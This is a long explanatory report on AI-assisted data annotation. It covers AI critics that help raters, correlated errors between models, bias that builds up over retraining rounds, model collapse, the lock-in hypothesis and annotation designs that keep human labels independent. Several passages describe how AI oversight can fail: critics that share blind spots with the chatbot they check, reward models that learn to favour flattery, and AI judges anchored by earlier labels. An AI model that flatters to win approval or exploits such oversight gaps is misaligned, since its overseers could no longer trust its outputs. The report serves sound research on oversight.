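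OpenAI has published more detail about AI review of working code than about AI help for raters. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can run programs and inspect the whole code base. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as the company's own.

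The people who use this reviewer want to fix their code, not score answers for training, but the results matter for raters too because the reviewer and Codex, the system that writes much of the code, are the same underlying model with different tasks. When the reviewer commented on code written by people, the author changed the code 53 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for code written entirely by Codex. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code.

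Both differences are consistent with the reviewer overlooking some of the mistakes that Codex tends to make. But the people responsible for Codex's code may also have been less inclined to change it, or its bugs may have been harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. Their collection of known bugs includes only bugs people had already confirmed, so it excludes any that the model and people both miss.

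In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct on code they had not written. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code and realised it was right only after investigating for an hour. A rater with a few minutes per answer will often have to go by how plausible a comment sounds. Trębacz also said that developers were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe.

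### The case for a critic and the case against it

The argument for giving raters a critic is that raters without one also put errors into the training data. Saunders and colleagues' participants missed 73 per cent of the planted flaws when working alone. Adding more independent raters would not help if the project took a majority vote. If each of five raters has a 27 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, at least three will notice it only 13 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, as in the assisted group, a majority will notice it 41 per cent of the time, provided their misses remain independent.

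The raters' independence is more useful if a project collects criticisms instead of votes. At least one of the five unaided raters would notice the flaw 79 per cent of the time, and could point it out to the others. But this requires five people to examine every answer closely, and it assumes every flaw is equally easy to see. If noticing a flaw requires knowledge that none of them has, all five will approve the answer.

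One objection to using an AI critic is that it may have the same blind spots as the chatbot, so that a person approves an answer with a flaw both models missed. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries and criticise them, and expected that as a critic it could recognise any mistake it could recognise as a writer. Such a critic can still be useful, because recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. But larger models did not clearly get better at explaining the flaws they could detect, and using one model for both tasks does not supply information the model lacks.

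Using a critic from another developer would help only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design did this more often, but so did more accurate models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement that comes from being right more often.

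More recent work found the same problem when AI systems judge answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that both erred in the same places. It is unclear from the paper how much of this comes from shared training and how much from disagreement among the people who provided the reference scores. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the formula for the effective number of annotators, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

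None of these four papers measured whether human raters notice flaws that the models miss, though this determines how much a person adds to a critic. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot gives 100 flawed answers. A rater working alone notices 40 of the flaws, and the critic points out 70. When they work together, the rater accepts every correct comment from the critic.

| How the misses are related | Rater alone | Critic alone | Rater with critic | Flawed answers approved with the critic's help |
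|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 70 | 82 | 18 |
| Shared | 40 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

If the misses are independent, the rater also notices 40 per cent of the 30 flaws that the critic missed, which adds 12. If they are shared, the rater notices only flaws that the critic pointed out and adds nothing. Misses can be shared because a flaw is hard for both people and models to spot, or because the rater stops looking when the critic has no comment.

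Raters can catch more flaws with an AI critic's help than without it, but that help can still make some flaws harder to train away. Suppose the critic points out every coding slip but never points out an outdated fact that it and the chatbot both learned from the same texts. Unaided raters notice each kind of flaw 40 per cent of the time. The reward model learns from all their ratings, so both kinds of flaw lower an answer's predicted score somewhat. If raters instead follow the critic completely, they penalise every coding slip but never the outdated fact. The total number of errors falls, but training no longer discourages the chatbot from repeating that fact.

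The example leaves out the critic's false alarms, which would lower the scores of good answers. It also assumes that raters mark an answer down whenever they notice a flaw. Training on human approval can make answers more popular without making them more correct, because reward models can learn to favour flattery and superficial style, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog.

### The experiment that is missing

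No public study appears to have examined what happens when a chatbot is trained on AI-assisted ratings and raters then use that chatbot as their critic. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test of a critic would compare chatbots trained on ratings made with and without its help. Because of the cost, they instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot. They explain that this could be wrong because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases in the ratings could make training worse.

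The usual tests of a reward model might not reveal such a change to a developer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures. The comparison that McAleese and colleagues describe would therefore have to test the finished chatbots, preferably on flaws that the critic is known to miss.

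OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to introduce critics like CriticGPT into its rating work, so parts of this loop may already exist inside companies. Outsiders have few ways to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. According to the textbook, as of 2026 no developer of an open model was known to have released all of the model's human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

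## How errors build up over repeated rounds of retraining

Most experiments with advised annotators stop after one group has received advice. A commercial model may go through many rounds of training, each on labels from people who consulted the previous version. Whether its errors level off or keep growing depends on how much of each error carries over from one round to the next.

### An illustrative formula

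The formula below illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate anything about a real project. Suppose that annotators who work alone have a bias of *h* points, and that training adds an error of *e* points, always in the same direction. The first model then has a bias of *h* + *e*. Annotators now consult it and move a share *w* (the adoption share) of the way from their own answers to the model's. If the model's bias is *b*, their labels have a bias of (1 − *w*)*h* + *wb*, and a new model trained only on these labels has

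next bias = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wb* + *e*

The bias stops changing when the next model's bias equals the current one's, which happens at

settled bias = *h* + *e* / (1 − *w*)

The fraction is a sum of training errors from past rounds. The newest error counts in full, the previous one has passed through the annotators once and counts *w* times as much, and the one before that counts *w*² times as much. The weights 1 + *w* + *w*² + … add up to 1/(1 − *w*). The table uses *h* = 3 and *e* = 2.

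| Annotators' use of advice | Settled bias of the labels | Settled bias of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 3 points | 5 points |
| *w* = 0.4 | 4.3 points | 6.3 points |
| *w* = 0.8 | 11 points | 13 points |
| *w* = 0.8, but a quarter of labels are unassisted | 6 points | 8 points |

In the last row, the unassisted labels reduce the average adoption share from 0.8 to 0.6, which doubles the remaining share of the annotators' own judgement from 0.2 to 0.4. The accumulated error depends on this remaining share, so the change removes 5 of the 13 points.

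The model's bias is 2 points above that of its training labels in every row. A developer who compared each new model with its latest labels would see the same small gap whether the model's bias had settled at 5 points or at 13. The bias also rises gradually. At *w* = 0.8 it is 5 points in the first model, 6.6 in the second and 7.9 in the third, and it takes about three retrainings to get halfway from 5 to 13.

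Errors that change direction from round to round do less damage, because they partly cancel. At *w* = 0.8, random training errors build up to about 1.7 times their typical single-round size, while a consistent error grows to five times its single-round size. Improvements build up too. With *w* = 0.6, if each round removed one point of bias instead of adding two, the model would settle at 0.5 points, well below the annotators' own 3.

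The formula treats *h* as fixed, but carry-over changes it. Suppose that after each round the annotators' unaided judgement moves a tenth of the way towards the model's. The bias then never levels off. With *w* = 0.4, both the annotators' bias and the model's eventually rise by about 0.3 points per round, and after ten rounds the annotators' own bias has roughly doubled. A tenth is plausible, since people who worked with an algorithm that overestimated movement by 25 points took on 2 to 5 points of its error. But no one knows whether such effects last from one training round to the next, and new annotators or feedback on right answers could bring *h* back down.

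The adoption share could change too. Annotators might stop trusting a model once its bias became obvious, which would slow the growth, or they might trust it more as it got better at other things.

### When training multiplies a bias

Training can also exaggerate whatever bias the labels already have. If it multiplies that bias by *g* before adding *e*, then

next bias = *g* × [(1 − *w*)*h* + *wb*] + *e*

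and the settled value becomes

settled bias = [*g*(1 − *w*)*h* + *e*] / (1 − *gw*)

This holds only while *gw* is below 1. Take *g* = 1.5, with *h* and *e* as before. The model's bias settles at about 12 points when *w* = 0.4 and at 38 when *w* = 0.6. Once *w* reaches 0.67, *gw* is at least 1, so each round carries over at least all of the old bias and adds more. The bias then grows until it reaches saturation, where the model gives the same answer every time. On a task with two equally common answers, like the face experiment, saturation is a bias of 50 points.

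If annotators copy everything, a multiplier of 1 is enough, because *gw* is then also 1. False alarms kept increasing under full adoption in the hospital simulations for a related reason.

The fivefold increase in the face experiment would make *g* equal to 5 and put the threshold at an adoption share of 0.2. These values may not hold in later rounds, because they depended on how noisy the labels were. If advice makes annotators more consistent, *g* may fall as *w* rises. The condition still shows that a developer needs to know both *g* and *w*, because a moderate adoption share can be harmless with one training method and lead to saturation with another.

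### Retraining on a model's own labels

*Data Feedback Loops*, by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto, contains a proof and experiments for the simpler case in which each round adds *m* human labels and *k* labels taken directly from the latest model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias never differs from the bias of the original human data by more than

(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ

where δ is the calibration error, the most by which training can shift the bias of a model's answers away from the bias of its training labels.

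This has the same form as the accumulated error in the illustration. If *k* of every *m* + *k* new labels come from the model, *w* is *k*/(*m* + *k*), and 1/(1 − *w*) is (*m* + *k*)/*m*. This factor is 5 when 80 per cent of new labels come from the model and 2 when 50 per cent do. The result is an upper limit on the bias. It assumes that the calibration error does not increase as the dataset grows, and if the error shrinks, the bias stays well below the limit.

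Calibration here means that a model's labels occur in the same proportions as those in its training data, whether or not each individual label is right. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart and twice as many labelled "nurse" as "doctor". The most accurate classifier calls all of them nurses, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that called a random two-thirds of them nurses would make more mistakes but keep the proportion the same. Some image classifiers also preserve the proportion, even though they always pick the most likely answer, because they have fitted their training data so closely that they reproduce its mix of labels.

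The first experiment used small pictures, half of which showed dogs. The researchers started with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the classifier called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 per cent respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. When the researchers trained each new classifier on a sample no larger than the first dataset, the bias grew more and came closer to the theoretical limit, which shows that the growing dataset had kept the bias smaller.

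The second experiment went very differently. Models had to identify what was happening in a photograph and who was doing it, and the researchers looked at activities for which about 70 per cent of the original labels were female. The first model labelled 90 per cent of the people doing these activities as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when most of the labels came from models and 95 per cent when half did. For activities that men usually performed in the photographs, the models' labels shifted towards male just as quickly.

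Human labels made up half of the new data in one of these conditions but barely helped, because the initial calibration error was 20 points. Twice that error is enough to allow the female share to pass 100 per cent, so the bound places no limit on it. In terms of the multiplier, training had roughly doubled the distance from an even split, from 20 points to 40, and with *g* = 2 and *w* = 0.5 the product is 1. This comparison is loose, since the dataset also kept its older labels, but it suggests that a developer who wants to limit a bias should look at the training method before setting a quota of human labels.

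In the third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences and then learned from its own completions, which made up 80 per cent of the new data. When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, the number of quotation marks per completion (a sign of repetitive text) rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the theoretical limit. Taori and Hashimoto say this is because such a model is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

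Training the model much longer on the same text stabilised the second method, reducing the final figure from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data. Calibration is a way to stop a bias from growing, but a well-calibrated model can still perform poorly.

If the people who write the *m* human labels also consult the model and move a share *w* towards it, only *m*(1 − *w*) of the labels act as independent human labels, and the illustrative factor becomes

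(*m* + *k*) / [*m*(1 − *w*)]

With 20 human and 80 model labels per round, advice that moves the human labels halfway to the model's raises the factor from 5 to 10. The dataset's records would still show 20 per cent human labels. Taori and Hashimoto list changes in human behaviour among the questions for future work.

### What researchers mean by avoiding collapse

Research on model collapse also follows models over many generations, but it mainly concerns lost variety. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues found that models irreversibly lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, *Nature*, 2024). They report the effect in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

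Rare cases vanish first because a random sample can miss them. If something occurs once in 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that only reproduces what is in its training sample will then never generate it, and neither will any successor trained on that model's output. In annotation, a label can disappear in a similar way if an adviser never suggests it and annotators gradually stop adding it.

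*Is model collapse inevitable? Breaking the curse of recursion by accumulating real and synthetic data*, a reply from the same year, proposes that developers add new data to the old instead of replacing it. A calculation for the simplest possible model, which estimates only an average, shows how much this limits random errors. If each generation trains only on a fresh sample from the previous one, the variance of its error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations the typical error is ten times the original. If the samples accumulate, generation *t* adds only 1/*t*² as much variance as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore never grows by more than about 28 per cent. Dey and Donoho (2024), cited in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), call this the π²/6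 pathway and argue that it is universal.

Keeping old labels when adding new ones helps less if the error is always in the same direction. Suppose every generation adds an error *e* and the model writes all the new labels. The bias of the *t*-th model is then *e* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*), which grows slowly but has no upper limit. It reaches 2.9*e* with the tenth model and 5.2*e* with the hundredth, compared with 10*e* and 100*e* if each dataset replaces the last. With advised annotators and *w* below 1, if all the new labels are assisted, keeping the old labels makes the bias approach its final value much more slowly but does not change that value. This delay may be enough protection for a developer who expects to retrain ten times.

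Aaron Snoswell of the Queensland University of Technology thinks the danger of catastrophic collapse might be overstated, partly because most research looked at synthetic data that replaces human data. The 2026 paper *Context Collapse* likewise concludes that carefully accumulating data can avoid catastrophic outcomes, but adds that synthetic data still makes it harder for models to improve.

### Whether a tenth of human data is enough

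Mark Lee thought collapse was unlikely if a tenth of the data came from humans. Research from 2026 includes thresholds much lower than that, and apparently some much higher.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that collapse is unavoidable for normally distributed data if synthetic samples replace all the real ones in every generation. It proposes keeping some real data, and even 1 per cent changes the outcome. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might be enough. According to Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools*, the single point worked even when synthetic data vastly outnumbered it, but the researchers tested a simpler class of models than a full AI system.

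*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work in which even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data. *Context Collapse* describes a result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of failure. An error can stop growing over the generations but remain large, and even a small error can keep the model's error rate above a minimum that more data won't lower. The table uses the simple formulas above to show how many times larger an error becomes than it would be after one round with fully independent labels. It assumes that the developer retrains only on the latest data, with no multiplier.

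| Independent human share of the data | Random error | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 20 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 100 |

If one in every hundred training examples comes from a human, random errors stop growing, so a researcher could accurately say that the human data had prevented collapse. The typical error would still be seven times what it would be if all the examples came from humans. If a tenth of them do, the typical random error is little more than double that level, so Lee's view is reasonable as a claim about collapse. However, a consistent training error of 2 points would still grow to 20.

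No fixed percentage can be right for every training method either. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that models stay within a stable range once the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. Other work shows that developers can move such thresholds. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a method that gives less weight to words the model already predicts very confidently. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times the proportion of synthetic data before showing signs of collapse.

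All these thresholds count data as human only if it is independent of the model, so AI assistance lowers the human share. Suppose a tenth of a dataset comes from people, and a third of them paste in a chatbot's answer, roughly the share that researchers estimated for the summarisation task in 2023. The independent share is then 6.7 per cent, and a consistent error would grow 15-fold instead of tenfold. If all the annotators' answers instead moved halfway towards the model's, the share would be 5 per cent and the error would grow 20-fold. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) links the dismissals of OpenAI contractors to model collapse for this reason, though no one has published the share of assisted work in that data or measured its effect on a model.

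Which items get independent labels matters as much as how many do. A project could collect a tenth of its labels without advice, but if those labels are all for easy, common items, *w* might still be close to 1 on the difficult ones. Errors on the difficult items would then build up as if the project had no independent labels.

Severe collapse has not yet appeared in widely used systems. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, there may have been no dramatic cases of sophisticated AI systems producing complete nonsense, but increasingly bland or inaccurate answers could be signs of a milder form. Blandness has many possible causes. The formulas also suggest that a slowly growing shared bias would be much harder to notice than nonsense.

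### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) extend the question from annotators to all chatbot users. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn the reinforced beliefs, until a population loses its diversity of opinion and may settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and people treat the report as independent evidence. But the report already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from beliefs that include the double count.

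How much this matters depends on two degrees of trust, λ₁ for the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking a belief as seriously as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and otherwise fail to. The product is the factor by which old confidence grows each time it travels from the AI to the people and back. Above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so chance errors from the first rounds never wash out. In simulations with a product of 0.9, all 15 runs approached the right number. With a product of 1.1, all 15 settled on wrong ones.

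The threshold resembles *gw* = 1 but has a different cause. Even when people have no bias and training adds no error, overconfidence is enough, because no one subtracts what the AI learned from them. With 100 people, any λ₁ and λ₂ above 0.1 exceed the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. It is weak because the model adds up everyone's confidence, though they acknowledge that people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows. If an AI gave the whole group a fixed total weight, adding members would no longer increase the product. The result also leaves out information the AI gets from elsewhere and people's attempts to check facts.

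A second set of simulations replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model from OpenAI, each started with an opinion from a Reddit debate, such as one on whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and combined all their opinions. In the debate about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions were divided at first but extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. On all four topics the group ended near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

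This simulation shows that repeated consultation can produce agreement among language models instructed to trust an authority. It is weak evidence about people, because the same model played every part and its biases may have determined which extreme prevailed. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics. The simulation involved no retraining, since the authority only read the agents' opinions.

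To get evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

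Over the year, diversity in these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers checked whether the trend bent downwards on the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. It did on the main measure at all three switches for which they had data. Results on the other measures were mostly similar, but weaker for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

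The effect was less clear for individual users. The researchers followed the 1 per cent who used the site most and controlled for time, language and other differences. In all six versions of the analysis, estimated diversity was lower after an update, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, and not in the main one (*p* = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues consider this early evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent conversations. It may be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask for. A narrower range of requests also does not show that anyone's beliefs have narrowed. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. The analysis covers only what users typed, not what the developer trained on, so it cannot establish that users' altered beliefs entered the next model.

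They suggest that outside researchers could test the human side of the loop with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. Companies could run larger trials with their own chatbots and follow users for longer. To test the rest of the loop, a company would also have to train separate models on the two groups' later conversations or ratings. The untried comparison of AI critics would require the same step.

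## Annotation projects that keep human judgement independent

How far errors build up over repeated retraining depends on how many labels are free of the model's influence. Annotation projects can protect some labels by controlling when annotators see the model's output, or by never showing it to some of them.

### People first, then the model

Characters in the language-learning app Duolingo speak short sentences in many languages, and each sentence should suit the character who says it. A child, for example, should not talk about her grandchildren. Annotators therefore mark what each sentence reveals about its speaker, using nine yes-or-no labels such as "male", "parent" and "vegetarian". *WhoSaidIt* describes how Duolingo's researchers revised these labels with help from language models.

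1. They started with about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages, which language experts had labelled over a long period under brief guidelines.
2. GPT-4o looked for patterns in up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per label and language. Experts reviewed what it found and wrote more detailed guidelines.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled a larger sample. The researchers selected texts in 11 languages, taking about two on which the model disagreed with the original label for every one on which it agreed.
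4. One trained annotator per language relabelled these texts without seeing the model's output.
5. A senior expert checked some labels at random and reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and the model. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

The relabelled set has about 3,000 texts for six of the labels and 2,362 for the other three. The annotators also labelled more than 10,000 texts in routine batches, again seeing the model's output only after making their first judgement.

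Compared with the final labels, the original annotations contained few false positives but many omissions. Precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. The model caught some of the omissions, such as the missing "vegetarian" label on "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"). It also made mistakes, such as treating any mention of "mom" as a sign that the speaker was a parent.

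These figures probably overstate how careless the original annotators were. The researchers had selected texts with disputed labels, and the new guidelines changed what some labels meant. "Adult", for example, now covered sentences about professional and financial responsibilities, so some apparent omissions had been correct under the old rules.

Even when annotators judge each item before seeing the model's output for it, that output can influence how they judge later items, as Glickman and Sharot's face experiment showed. *WhoSaidIt* does not specify whether annotators saw the model's output after each text or only after a whole batch. Showing it only after the batch would at least prevent this influence within the batch.

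The model's label could also anchor the senior expert who reviews a disagreement. A project could reduce this risk by showing the expert the two labels in random order without naming their sources. Errors that the annotator and the model share never appear as disagreements, so only the random checks can find them. At Duolingo, such errors could come from the guidelines, which a model helped develop and which now also serve as the models' instructions. A mistaken rule would lead people and models to the same wrong label even if neither saw the other's answer.

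### What answering first achieves, and what it costs

Designs that make people commit to an answer before they see advice are called cognitive forcing functions. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), earlier studies found that such designs are more reliable than explanations at reducing people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

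The timing of advice seems to matter. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people gave estimates closer to an anchor when they saw it before the relevant information than when they saw it afterwards. On average, their estimates lay 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when it came last. The paper's reported effect size (0.52) is smaller than its averages and standard deviations imply (about 0.8), so the exact figures need confirmation.

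People who answer first may still change their answers a great deal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue before and after they saw an AI's estimate. This makes it possible to calculate the adoption share directly:

*w* = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

On average, people in the study moved about halfway (0.51) from their first answer to the AI's, and they relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their final answers were therefore far from independent, so a project that wants unadvised judgements needs to keep the first ones.

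Some of the change between passes may come simply from annotators looking again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement between annotators rose from the first to the second pass on all three tasks. For film-review ratings, it rose from 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. A fair comparison therefore also gives annotators without advice a second look.

Asking annotators for an unaided answer takes up much of the time that suggestions save. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50 per cent longer to judge the emotions in short texts when the researchers hid the model's labels. Agreement fell slightly, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. That made sense for saving time, but seeing the labels could itself have caused the higher agreement.

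Annotators may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

People can also anchor on their own first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's output until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence and a confidence level. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make people cling to their own mistakes.

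### Showing advice on some items only

Another option is to give advice only where it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of advice on an item as the expected reduction in people's error. They prove that the best policy is to show advice where this value is highest, and never where it is negative.

No one can observe the same decision both with and without advice, so the method uses decisions that different people made about similar items, some with advice and some without. An organisation that advises everyone cannot use the method because it has no unadvised decisions to learn from.

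The researchers tested the method on recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79 per cent of the time without advice and 76 per cent when they always saw it. When the learned policy selected at most 30 per cent of emails for advice, accuracy reached about 81 per cent. Giving advice on the emails that were hardest for the model never beat giving none, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases.

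The results were weaker in live tests with 545 participants, which compared the policy with letting people request advice themselves. The policy led to higher accuracy in classifying noisy images (80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent) but made no significant difference for emails, where participants followed 85 per cent of the advice the policy gave them and 96 per cent of the advice they requested.

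Withholding some advice can also make people more receptive to the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions, giving their own answer first each time. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions, and the instructions described this as deliberate. Everyone then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

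Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, selective advice raised acceptance on those last decisions from 38 to 53 per cent, and they seemed to find the task less mentally tiring. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73 to 68 per cent, but not significantly.

If these rates held throughout a project, hiding a quarter of the advice would not make confident annotators' labels more independent overall. In every 100 cases where the AI disagreed with them, they would adopt its answer in about 40 (53 per cent of the 75 where they saw it), compared with 38 if they always saw it. The advice in this experiment was always sound, so the result doesn't show whether they would also accept more bad advice.

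### Scoring labels when no right answer is known

Annotators may consult a chatbot even when the project shows them no advice. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find people who copy a model's labels that needs no correct answers for comparison.

Rewarding agreement alone would also reward people who copy the same chatbot. Zhang and colleagues instead have the project label the items with a language model and group them by the model's label. Within each group, an annotator earns credit when their label matches another annotator's label for the same item, and loses credit when it matches another annotator's label for a different item.

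Suppose a model calls 100 comments toxic. Two careful annotators each label 80 of them toxic, and their labels match on 90 comments. One annotator's label for a comment would match the other's label for a randomly chosen comment 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Each annotator's score is the difference, 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. Someone who copies the model labels all 100 toxic and so matches a careful annotator 80 per cent of the time, whether the labels are for the same comment or different ones. The copier therefore scores zero.

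The method assumes that the items are broadly similar and that annotators make similar kinds of errors. It also requires that, after accounting for the answers of the project's own model, careful people's answers share more information with each other than answers copied from a model share with careful answers or with other copied answers. This held in the researchers' data when the copiers and the project used the same model. A stronger assumption, that the project's model explains all the similarity between copied answers, did not hold, because separate answers from one model still had something in common.

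Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, replacing some annotators with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or usually gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that each method scored a genuine annotator above a cheater.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Agreement above chance | Agreement beyond the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
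| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method's advantage was largest for preference data. For the comments, an older method that corrects only for chance did nearly as well. Labelling half the items with a model was usually enough to beat that older method. If a project does not know which chatbot its annotators use, it can calculate each annotator's score with several models and keep the lowest.

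Some genuine annotators scored below the average cheater. They may have been careless or had harder items, but someone who honestly judges as the model does would also score badly. The tests covered only people who copy or guess on whole items. The guarantee against more complicated strategies, such as thinking first and then letting a chatbot change some answers, depends on the stronger assumption that failed. The method is therefore better at detecting copying than a small shift in everyone's answers.

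### An AI judge that sees an earlier label

A project might use another AI system to check its labels, but AI judges can be anchored by earlier labels too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on advertising and other campaign messages, which people had sorted into three categories of compliance with the rules. On 219 messages, its accuracy was 76 per cent when the prompt included no earlier label and 68 per cent when it included a wrong one.

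The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 22 per cent of them when it did not see the old label, but only 11 per cent when it did. The prompts with the label also included an attempt number and described the item as a revision, so the label may not account for the entire effect.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. In a separate test, where it scored a summary from 0 to 5, a similar warning did not help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the shift larger. The simplest protection is to leave earlier labels out of the prompt. Even then, a model judge may share the adviser's errors, as models often do, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a person who has not seen the advice.

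### A plan for 10,000 items

A project can measure how much AI advice influences annotators by randomly assigning part of the data collection to an unassisted arm, where annotators see no AI advice. The numbers in the following plan are illustrative.

Suppose 100 annotators each judge whether 100 different chatbot replies are acceptable, and an AI adviser also labels all 10,000 replies. The project randomly assigns 20 annotators to an unassisted arm, where they judge 2,000 replies without seeing the adviser's labels. The other 80 annotators judge the remaining 8,000. For 7,000 of these, they see the adviser's label alongside the reply. For the other 1,000, chosen at random, they see the label only after they answer.

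The project assigns each person, rather than each item, to one arm, so that the effects of AI assistance cannot carry over into the unassisted labels. If separate groups labelled the same items, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, differences between items would not affect the comparison, but the project would have to pay for each item to be labelled at least twice.

If *A* is the share of assisted labels that match the adviser's and *U* is the share of unassisted labels that do, then

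*w* = (*A* − *U*) / (1 − *U*)

With *U* at 70 per cent and *A* at 82 per cent, advice has raised annotators' agreement with the adviser by 12 of a possible 30 percentage points, so *w* is 0.4.

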